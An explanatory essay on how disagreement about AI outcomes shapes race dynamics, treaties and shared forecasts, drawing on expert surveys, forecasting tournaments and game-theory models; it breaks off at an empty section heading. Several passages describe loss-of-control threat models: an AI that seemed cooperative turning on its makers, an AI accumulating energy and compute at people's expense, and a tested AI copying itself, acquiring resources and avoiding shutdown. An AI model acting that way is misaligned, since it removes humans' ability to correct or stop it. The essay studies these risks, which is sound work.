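# How disagreement about AI outcomes affects coordination, unilateral action and the value of shared forecasts

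## What people disagree about, and why it might matter

Several companies, some with strong government backing, are trying to build AI systems that match and then surpass people at most kinds of mental work. Researchers call an AI that can do most work humans do artificial general intelligence (AGI), and one that far exceeds humans at nearly all of it superintelligence. The engineers, officials and scholars closest to the subject disagree about what either would bring. Some expect that the first country or company to build either will dominate all the others. Some expect humans to lose control of the machines. Others expect change on the scale of electricity, with large gains and considerable disruption, but in a world that still works in roughly the same way.

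The dispute matters in practice because many proposals for managing AI need several parties to hold back together, through a treaty, a joint pause or a safety standard that competitors also observe. Parties who expect different things from AI may see no reason to hold back at the same time or make the same sacrifices. A shared forecast might therefore make cooperation easier, and might make any one company or government less likely to rush ahead, or to attack a rival, on its own. But the effect depends heavily on the forecast's content. For example, two governments that agreed that the first superintelligence would rule the world might fight over it.

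### Three families of expectation

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts public statements by AI researchers, executives and policy writers into three "doctrines". Its four authors work at ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on superintelligence, and at Conjecture, an AI company, and they end with a call for urgent international controls. Their sorting is useful even to people who reject that call, because it isolates the assumptions the experts disagree about.

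People who hold the dominance doctrine expect the first actor with superintelligence to gain overwhelming power over everyone else. They think AI systems will eventually do most AI research. The pace of progress will then depend on how good the best AI already is, so a small lead will grow until nobody can close it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays are a main text of this school, thought a lead of only months could be decisive. On this view, the leader will then use its AI to develop missile defences that can weaken nuclear retaliation, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's forces before they can respond, and billions of drones. This would give it what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could easily disarm the rest and stay on top.

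Those who hold the extinction doctrine accept most of that account of speed and power. They disagree with the dominance side about loss of control, in which humans can no longer direct, correct or stop powerful AI systems. Both groups think that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would defeat any human attempt to control it. The dominance side expects engineers to solve the alignment problem, getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, before anyone builds such a system, but the extinction side thinks they are not on track to do so. Humans could lose control suddenly, when an AI that had seemed cooperative turned on its makers, or gradually, as companies and armies handed decisions to AI to keep up with competitors who had already done so. Almost any goal takes energy and computing power to pursue, and an AI that kept gathering both would eventually take what people need to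 live.

The replacement doctrine is the loosest of the three. Its supporters expect AI to take over much of the work people now do, faster and more cheaply, while states, markets and property survive. Some are optimistic about this and others are pessimistic. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, expects AI to change jobs and create new ones. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine fear an "intelligence curse", in which rulers who can get their wealth from machines lose their reason to educate workers or listen to them, as rulers of oil states sometimes have.

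Many in the replacement camp think AGI is decades away, but Amadori and colleagues also place there some essays by executives who expect it within a few years, so timelines alone do not separate the three doctrines. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that many now expect AGI within a decade and that a few think it has already arrived. Someone who expects AGI within a decade could still hold any of the three doctrines.

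The idea that a lead can become permanent is the most directly disputed. Arbel and Tokson argue in Lawfare that military AI competition has no finish line and that rivals rapidly copy advances because AI knowledge leaks. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that the top model among users of the coding tool Cursor changed nearly every month in 2025, and that a batch of Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year came within a few per cent of the American leaders at about a tenth of the price. This is evidence against a lasting lead under present conditions, but it is much less informative about the case the dominance school has in mind, where AI has taken over AI research and the gap widens faster than rivals can copy the leader's advances. The political scientist James Fearon doubts even that case, arguing that countermeasures could protect a nuclear arsenal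 against a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues compare such speculation to gorillas working out how humans might beat them.

Amadori and colleagues concede that few people fit one doctrine neatly and that many experts hedge. They cite Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, under all three doctrines. He has written that democracies might turn a temporary AI lead into a durable one, and has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. He has also described a future in which AI cures most diseases while the familiar order of states survives. Someone with those views can support both a race and a slowdown in the same year without contradicting himself.

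Other scholars group the views differently. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, distinguish existential-risk proponents, accelerationists who want AI unleashed, and critical scholars. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, object to sorting people into camps at all. They list many separate disputes, such as whether AI will soon do most economically useful tasks, whether companies profit from talk of extinction, and how much anyone can steer a technology's development. They do find one root difference between the communities that call themselves AI ethics and AI safety, which is how likely each thinks it is that AI will be beyond anyone's control. This affects how urgent the problem looks, where money should go, and whether each side believes the other is arguing in good faith.

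### What each expectation recommends

A government that believes a lead in AI can become permanent cannot accept coming second, so it has reason to spend heavily on its own laboratories, deny its rivals the best chips and keep its methods secret. A company with the same belief has reason to scale up as fast as it can and guard its models against theft. A government that has already fallen behind has reason to spy, sabotage or attack before the leader's advantage is complete. Aschenbrenner's plan was for the United States to secure victory and then offer China a deal on safety and non-proliferation from a position of strength.

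If nobody can control a superintelligence, building one first is worth nothing, and it makes sense for everyone to stop or slow down together. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no pause followed. People who expect AI to replace human workers have less use for either racing or pausing. They talk about spreading AI through the economy, retraining workers, taxing capital instead of labour, and deciding who is responsible for a machine's mistakes.

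Whether officials want to sell advanced chips to China depends partly on their forecasts for AI. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (May 2026), leading officials under President Biden came to fear that AGI was near and that whoever had it first would be unbeatable, and they tried to cut off China's supply of advanced chips. Sriram Krishnan, an adviser to President Trump, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI chief, preferred that Chinese systems run on American chips rather than have China build its own. Officials who expect a sprint to AGI see chip sales to China as helping an enemy, while those who expect a long contest for market share see China as a customer.

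People with different forecasts can also support the same policy. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher quoted by Amadori and colleagues, points out that people who find superintelligence far-fetched may still want their country to stay ahead in an important "normal" technology, and so support some of the same measures as people who expect superintelligence. People can likewise agree on safety rules for different reasons. Bristow and colleagues find that the ethics and safety communities support many of the same regulations despite disagreeing about runaway AI. Joint action therefore doesn't strictly require a shared forecast. A shared forecast may matter more when the action demands a large sacrifice, since someone who doubts the danger will accept a reporting rule much more readily than they will give up a lead.

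### Disagreement, and what resembles it

Two actors disagree when they assign different probabilities to the same outcome. Shown identical test results for a new model, one laboratory's safety team might put the chance of losing control at 1 per cent and another's at 20. If both teams put it at 50 per cent, they are very uncertain but they agree. One side has private information when it knows something the other does not. Rendall and colleagues mention a state that enters a confrontation unaware that an enemy has already compromised its systems in a secret cyberattack. In a conflict of interest, the actors want different results, though they may know the same things and accept the same probabilities. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes two powers that both see that a race might end in extinction. Each races anyway because the whole world would share that risk, while only the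 winner would gain supremacy.

These conditions call for different remedies. Inspections can reveal private information, and research can reduce uncertainty. Neither necessarily ends a disagreement, because people can draw opposite conclusions from the same report. A forecast that everyone accepts will not by itself remove a conflict of interest. Real cases combine these conditions. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and Rendall and colleagues consider current measurements of its abilities imprecise and often wrong. They expect governments to disagree about how AI shifts the balance of power, so two sides might go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning.

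A forecast about AI is shared when several actors accept its estimate of how likely each outcome is, and each knows that the others accept it. Suppose officials in Washington and Beijing privately conclude that a race would probably end in disaster, but each group thinks the other still hopes to win. Their forecasts are identical, yet neither can count on the other's restraint. They lack common knowledge, which exists when everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on indefinitely.

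Such knowledge might restrain unilateral action, which is a step that affects others and is taken without their agreement. Examples include racing, releasing a model, sabotage, attack and pausing alone. Pausing alone may be the cautious choice and still give the lead to someone less careful.

### Two games

Game theorists use payoff tables to show when restraint can last. In each table below, A and B each choose whether to hold back or race. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second, and higher numbers are better.

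The prisoner's dilemma looks like this:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing instead of 3, and if B races, A gets 1 instead of 0. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 each, though they could have had 3 each by holding back. Neither is mistaken about the facts, and both would still race if they knew the payoffs perfectly.

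In a coordination game, each player does best by matching the other. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a game of this kind, which they call a trust dilemma:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(Their printed table swaps the 0 and the 2, which does not fit the game they describe in words.) Now A prefers to hold back if B does, and to race only if B races. A's choice therefore depends on how much it trusts B. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back gives A an average of 10*p*, and racing gives 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better once *p* exceeds one in nine, about 11 per cent. If joint restraint were worth only 3 to each player, A would need to be more than 50 per cent sure that B would hold back. Katzke and Futerman conclude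 that inspection need not be perfect when a race is dangerous enough, because modest trust is enough.

Which payoff table fits AI depends largely on the forecast. Someone confident of controlling a superintelligence places a high value on winning alone, which creates the prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think this confidence is inconsistent, because a machine able to overwhelm a superpower's armed forces would be ruinous if it escaped control, would give rivals a reason to attack before it was finished, and would put the few people who commanded it beyond the reach of their own country's laws.

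Disagreement can lead both players to race even when one is ready to cooperate. Suppose A thinks they are playing a coordination game and B thinks they are in a prisoner's dilemma. B will race whatever A does. A knows this, so A puts *p* at zero and races too, despite being willing to hold back. The result is the same if A mistakenly believes that B sees a prisoner's dilemma.

### Would a common forecast help?

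In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a book chapter on the rhetoric of the AI race, Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that a "lack of shared understanding of the stakes" is likely to be destabilising, and to undermine national strategies, international agreements and deterrence, whether or not superintelligence is near. He compares this with mutually assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which either side could destroy the other even after being struck first. He asks whether it would have worked if decision-makers within countries had held vastly different ideas of what nuclear weapons could do. Deterrence requires leaders to believe the threat, and a leader who thought the hydrogen bomb was just a somewhat larger conventional bomb might have accepted risks that terrified his colleagues.

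The comparison illustrates the point well but is weak evidence for it. Governments had exploded nuclear weapons and measured the results, whereas Rendall and colleagues note that superintelligence is still theoretical and that policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. If a common understanding of the bomb depended on evidence of the damage and deaths it caused, there may be no comparable evidence about AI until it is too late to use. That is partly why Amadori and colleagues want governments to set up controls without waiting for a consensus.

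A stronger claim than Ó hÉigeartaigh's is that a shared forecast would reduce dangerous unilateral moves. Katzke and Futerman come close to this when they suggest that, once awareness of the danger was common among political leaders, the prospect of conflict might be enough to enforce a treaty. But their own worked example shows that agreement about AI alone would not always be enough. In it, American planners put a 10 per cent chance on losing control of a superintelligence they are about to build. They put a 20 per cent chance on China building one if they abstain, and they rate Chinese dominance as badly as extinction. On those figures building looks safer than waiting, and it would still look safer if Chinese planners accepted every number. The decision would change if the 20 per cent estimate fell below 10, but that estimate is about a rival's conduct, which a forecast of the technology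 does not cover.

Some kinds of ignorance about AI may make war less likely. Katzke and Futerman observe that a state unaware of superintelligence's importance has no motive to race for it or to attack a rival that does. Rendall and colleagues agree that dismissing the idea of superintelligence may lower the risk of preventive war, but they add that the same complacency leads governments to underestimate the danger of AI escaping control. Persuading every government that superintelligence decides everything would end that complacency, along with any protection it gives against war.

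On the rival view, disagreement guards against everyone making the same mistake. If all the laboratories and ministries worked from one forecast and it was wrong, nobody would be preparing for what happened. Rendall and colleagues describe a plausible case in which early success at aligning AGI persuades governments, companies and the public that the problem is over. They see a precedent in states that have come to trust deterrence for ever after decades without nuclear war. Bristow and colleagues draw on research on political conflict that gives the idea some support. They argue that when opinions don't line up into opposed blocs, echo chambers are less likely to form, and people with mixed views can explain each side to the other.

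Such variety of opinion gives more protection when a reckless step needs the consent of many parties, because a single doubter can then block it. Doubters can't block a step that any one laboratory can take alone. Rendall and colleagues warn that even actors who try to behave responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe, and that the least cautious of them may then decide for everyone.

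## Surveys and forecasting studies: how wide the disagreement is and whether discussion narrows it

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe, informally called P(doom), at 99 per cent, while Yann LeCun puts it at effectively zero. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) uses these two estimates to show how far apart prominent researchers are. Most researchers are somewhere in between. Several groups have surveyed them since 2012, and one also had people with opposed views argue for weeks and recorded whether their estimates changed.

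### What researchers answer

In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in one of six leading AI venues in the previous year (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). About 15 per cent of the people they contacted took part. Some respondents gave a probability for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each answered one of three versions of the question, which differed in the cause or the time limit.

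| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Depending on the version, between 41 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more. The team had also used the first two versions in 2022 and got the same medians, so the arrival of ChatGPT and GPT-4 had not changed the typical answer.

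The median estimate was higher for extinction through loss of control of AI than for extinction from AI by any cause, even though the first is only one form of the second and so can't be more likely. Different people answered each version, and naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Non-specialists can be far more sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million between two ways of asking. The estimates were much lower when the question included example odds for other unlikely events. A median of 5 per cent is therefore a rough indication at best. The spread of answers to a given version is better evidence, because everyone who answered it had read the same words.

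Part of that spread comes from each person's own uncertainty. Sixty-four per cent of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad long-run outcomes. About 68 per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, tried to separate uncertainty from disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute launched this panel in June 2025 to question the same AI scientists, executives, policy researchers, economists and skilled forecasters repeatedly. About half the variation in the experts' answers came from disagreement between experts, and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. For example, the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would help to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one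 of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A tenth of the experts put the chance at 95 per cent or more, and another tenth put it at 10 per cent or less.

The 2023 survey also included a question about what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future, assuming any change in speed affected all projects equally. About 35 per cent wanted slower progress, 38 per cent faster progress and 27 per cent the current speed. Nobody could fall behind a rival under that assumption, so competition can't easily explain the split. These researchers would have disagreed about a joint slowdown even if everyone had been certain to keep to it.

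In a group of 671 respondents, 56 per cent also thought their view of when machines would outperform humans at every task differed at least moderately from the typical researcher's. In the same group, 55 per cent attributed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. This makes a shared forecast harder to reach, because someone who thinks another person's worry comes from a misunderstanding is unlikely to treat it as evidence. There was more agreement about a modest next step, with 70 per cent wanting society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

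As of January 2026, AI Impacts, which runs this survey, had published no newer wave, only a reanalysis of the 2023 answers and notes on its methods. The most recent figures come from the panel's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert's estimate of the probability of a catastrophe depended heavily on how fast AI improves before 2030. A catastrophe here means an AI-related event that kills more than 10 per cent of the people alive within five years.

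| Deadline for the catastrophe | If AI is only a capable assistant in 2030 | If AI in 2030 matches or beats the best humans |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before one this large could happen. Much of the apparent disagreement about danger may therefore be disagreement about speed. The panel also expected great benefits from rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports forecasts of a ten-year rise in life expectancy and more than a million fewer deaths from diseases that nobody can yet eradicate. A government could accept the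 forecasts of both risks and benefits and still be unsure whether to speed up or slow down AI progress.

### Whether argument moves people

Field's survey included a small test of persuasion. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published machine-learning papers, and 111 responded. They rated nine statements about AI risk, read a short passage assigned at random, then rated the statements again. The four passages were the AI scientist Stuart Russell on the alignment problem, the computer scientist Bill Joy on dangerous technologies, Aschenbrenner's account of the near future, and a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per passage, so the test could have detected only a large effect. A few minutes' reading is also unlikely to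 change professionals' views of their own field much.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 169 people forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another, with rewards for both accuracy and persuasive argument. Some were specialists in AI or in other dangers such as nuclear war. Others were "superforecasters", generalists with outstanding records in predicting political events. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Neither group had persuaded the other much. The blogger Scott Alexander objected that many participants had hardly met the arguments before and had too little time to absorb them, with only a couple of months to cover AI and a dozen other questions.

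The institute designed a follow-up partly to answer such objections. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes it as an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had given AI extinction less than a 1 per cent chance in the tournament. They also recruited 11 concerned participants, whom they expected to give an AI catastrophe more than a 10 per cent chance. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the two sides read, wrote and debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with an opponent in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

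The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that kept the human population tiny or destitute for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25 to 20 per cent.

The debate caused little of even that small movement. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six said their reason was the public and political response to GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered theirs. The two sides still disagreed even though they largely understood each other's arguments. When the researchers asked each side for the other's best arguments, the summaries closely matched what the opponents had written.

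This study is the most direct evidence available on whether discussion narrows the gap, and its result is discouraging. But it had only 22 participants, whom the organisers chose because they disagreed strongly. Many of the concerned participants were recruited through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study. A minister who had never formed a view of AI might be much easier to persuade than a superforecaster who had defended a very low estimate for months.

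### How to measure a crux

Participants spent much of the eight weeks looking for cruxes, which the study defined as questions that would be answered soon, usually by 2030, and whose answers would change someone's estimate of the long-term danger. To measure a crux, the researchers asked each participant how likely the event in question was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. They used those answers and the participant's overall estimate to calculate how likely a catastrophe would be if the event did not happen.

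Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a fairly strong crux with two imaginary people, one concerned and one sceptical. The concerned person is thinking of an event that would be reassuring, and the sceptic of a different event that would be alarming.

| | Concerned person | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe today | 25% | 1% |
| Chance that the event happens by 2030 | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
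| Chance of catastrophe if it does not | 29.7% | 0.41% |

If the reassuring event happens, the concerned person's estimate drops by 18.8 percentage points. If it doesn't, their estimate rises by 4.7 points. Weighted by probability, the average size of the change is 0.2 × 18.8 + 0.8 × 4.7, or about 7.5 points. For the sceptic, it is 0.2 × 2.37 + 0.8 × 0.59, or a little under 1 point, although the alarming event would more than triple their estimate. In both cases, the probability-weighted average of the two possible later estimates must equal today's estimate, because someone who expected on balance to become more worried should be more worried already.

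Rosenberg and colleagues call the expected change in one person's belief from learning the answer to a question the "value of information". They also calculated how much closer the answer would bring pairs of opponents. One of the best questions was whether METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would alarm the sceptics, who wanted real demonstrations, while years of progress without one would somewhat reassure the concerned group. Yet for the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow the gap only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5 per cent.

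This is partly a matter of arithmetic. A sceptic who puts the danger at 0.1 per cent cannot consistently see more than a 10 per cent chance of later putting it above 1 per cent, so the average movement has to be small. The actual movement could still be large if something unlikely happened. The researchers also didn't ask how people would respond to several alarming events together, which might bring the groups closer than the answers about single events suggest.

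### What the gap is made of

Different expectations for the next few years explain little of the disagreement about extinction. Experts and superforecasters in the tournament often agreed about near-term AI, and in the follow-up no single question about events before 2030 accounted for more than about a tenth of the gap. Near-term economic effects, which are often debated in public, were weak cruxes. Concerned participants would learn most from progress in alignment research, and sceptics from new lethal technologies or from AI systems caught seeking power.

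The two groups differed more clearly in their longer-term forecasts. Both put the chance of AI outperforming humans in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100 at about 90 per cent. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Their estimates of the chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable within the next thousand years were fairly close, at 40 per cent for the concerned group and 30 per cent for the sceptics. The sceptics thought that such outcomes would take longer, that killing everyone would be hard, and that society would respond in time. The difference in dates may matter as much for joint restraint as the difference in probabilities, because someone who expects the transition in 2450 can take the danger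 seriously and still see no reason to give anything up this decade.

The two groups' expectations rested on different standards of evidence. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted forecasts that depend on many steps of reasoning. The concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, and was more willing to follow a theoretical argument to its conclusion. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* thought the concerned side had no choice but to rely on theory, since anyone who predicts a break with history needs to explain why history will stop being a guide. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument that fails to persuade people with proven records of prediction probably isn't good enough.

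Field's simpler explanation is that many sceptics don't know the research. His respondents fell into two clusters, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as a potentially uncontrollable agent. Sixty-three per cent had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. People who knew such concepts were less likely to think the risks overstated. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AI more capable than its supervisors, 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

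Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that AI risks are overstated, which is weak evidence that ignorance causes scepticism. The correlation accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that view, and people who already fear AI are more likely to read about its dangers. Ignorance also cannot explain the views of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, who read the main arguments, questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere, and hardly changed their minds.

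In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the source of the dispute in interviews from Lex Fridman's podcast, where nobody was trying to reconcile the speakers' views. They used several language models to extract arguments and classify each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. Two human coders checked the results for thirty speakers. The researchers then paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones from other speakers, and 82 per cent of the 9,182 pairs contradicted each other. For conclusions about AI's effects on jobs, 37 per cent of pairs did.

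The two sides of the existential risk debate differed mainly over forecasts and cause and effect. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both treat extinction as unacceptable and agree about what present systems can do, but they disagree about how fast new abilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Values mattered more in arguments about AI companions, where one speaker accepted that a chatbot had made people less lonely but doubted that this was the kind of connection worth having.

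Podcast guests may leave out their real reasons, and Koçak and colleagues found that speakers left values unstated more often than any other kind of premise, so the method could miss some conflicts over values. But their result fits that of the adversarial collaboration, whose participants also disagreed mostly about what would happen. Evidence could in principle settle such a dispute, though the best cruxes anyone found would settle only a small part of it by 2030.

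### How the forecasts have turned out

Forecasters of every kind have tended to underestimate how fast AI would improve. In the 2022 tournament, experts expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters in 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, an online reference page, reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to AI test results that then occurred. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave AI an even chance of solving long-standing problems such as the Millennium Prize Problems by about 2050. Two years later, the expert panel's median forecast was a 60 per cent chance by 2040, which implies an earlier date, although that question required AI only to help with the solution.

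Estimates of when AI will match humans at everything have moved too, though in jumps. Bostrom and Müller surveyed specialists in 2012 and 2013 for *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, and the typical answer put the date for even odds of high-level machine intelligence between about 2040 and 2050. By 2019, researchers expected many individual milestones much sooner than they had three years earlier. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) found that 296 researchers expected an AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, compared with 2059 in the 2016 forecast. In the AI Impacts series, the date for machines that beat human workers at every task moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, and then moved to 2047 in the next survey. These dates also depend on the form of the question. People who named a year for a given probability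 put even odds 17 years away, while people who gave probabilities for fixed years put them 34 years away.

The expert panel has had the same trouble over much shorter periods. Its median expert expected the best score on a hard programming test to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent on one set of the problems soon after the survey closed. In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task that AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year. The median forecast was a task that would take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before that survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

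These misses do not show which side is right about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the 38 tournament questions, about AI and other subjects, that had answers by mid-2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The group with longer timelines predicted 2025 progress very slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. Short-range accuracy therefore hasn't shown whose long-range estimates others should adopt.

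Being wrong does seem to have brought the groups closer on one subject, how much AI will matter. The panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in the summer of 2025 and again nine months later, using a ten-point scale on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took part both times. The experts' average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17. By the second survey, the superforecasters' median date for AGI was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050. Superforecasters also put the probability that AI would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage in a single event before the end of 2050 at 70 per cent, compared with the experts' 62 per cent.

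Nine months of events thus seem to have narrowed disagreement among these forecasters more than eight weeks of debate did in the adversarial collaboration. The comparison is loose because the participants and questions differed, most panellists' ratings stayed within a point of their earlier ones, and nobody knows how much their views would have shifted without the new models. Agreeing about AI's importance is also very different from agreeing about extinction, the question on which the sceptics had been hardest to move. If AI's importance is easier to agree on, governments may come to see AI as decisive before they agree that it is dangerous, which would encourage them to race to develop it.

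Some evidence suggests that people would change their minds if their peers did. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for each side was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because participants would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of surprising new information. Participants' deference to their peers could also explain the result. Either way, a sceptic who changes position may be better than an opponent at persuading other sceptics.

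### The public and the people who decide

Members of the public in the expert panel gave a 35 per cent chance of a single large, harmful accident, compared with the experts' 62 per cent. But they were less hopeful overall, with 42 per cent expecting AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5 per cent of experts and nearly 70 per cent of superforecasters.

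American polls show wide support for caution. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites polling by the Future of Life Institute in which 64 per cent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until its makers could show it was safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for this position, but a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported the result. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing human extinction, and about 60 per cent of Americans backed the institute's call for a six-month pause. Respondents could support a pause without giving anything up, and none of these questions covered what they would accept if China carried on developing AI.

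There is much less comparable evidence from China. The AI Impacts survey found that researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task 11 years earlier than other researchers did. That group covers all of Asia and includes people who now work in the West, so the result is weak evidence of Chinese opinion. None of the studies described here surveyed the officials in Washington and Beijing whose forecasts would matter most in a race, or measured what each group believed the other expected.

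### What a stated probability leaves out

Two people can mean different things by the same probability, and they can also disagree about a probability even when they have the same information. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a six-sided die that has a star on one side and might have stars on three others. Someone who counts only the known star will put the chance of rolling a star at one in six, while someone who counts every side that could have one will say four in six. A decision-maker who hears only one of these numbers will not learn how much of it reflects ignorance.

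Survey questions can also measure something other than what readers assume. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous writer titotal noticed that the expert panel's question about slow and rapid AI progress had panellists predict what the rest of the panel would say had happened, rather than estimate how likely each scenario was. The institute had wanted a question it could score later. It corrected its wording but maintained that its main findings stood. Forecasts of other people's verdicts are useful for studying common knowledge but a poor substitute for forecasts of AI progress.

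Survey results are also used in policy arguments, where the choice between a median and a mean can matter a great deal. In their model of two states competing to build superintelligence, Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. They base this partly on the share of AI Impacts respondents who gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The 15 per cent figure is close to that survey's mean answers but up to three times its medians, so an analyst who used the medians would assume a much lower risk from racing.

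People's probability estimates do not determine what they will do. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration wrote that a 1 per cent chance of losing 60 per cent of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25 per cent chance, since both were far too high. If most sceptics thought that way, the two sides could have backed the same restraints without changing their forecasts. People who agree on the danger can still choose differently if they disagree about what a rival will do.

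## Models of an AI race: how beliefs about danger decide between racing and restraint

A government or company deciding whether to race has to weigh the prize for building advanced AI first against the harm that careless building could cause. Several teams of economists, philosophers and policy researchers have modelled this choice mathematically. Their models can show what a rational actor would do given a particular belief about the danger, and what would change if its rival came to share that belief, but they can't show how dangerous AI is.

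### The RAND game

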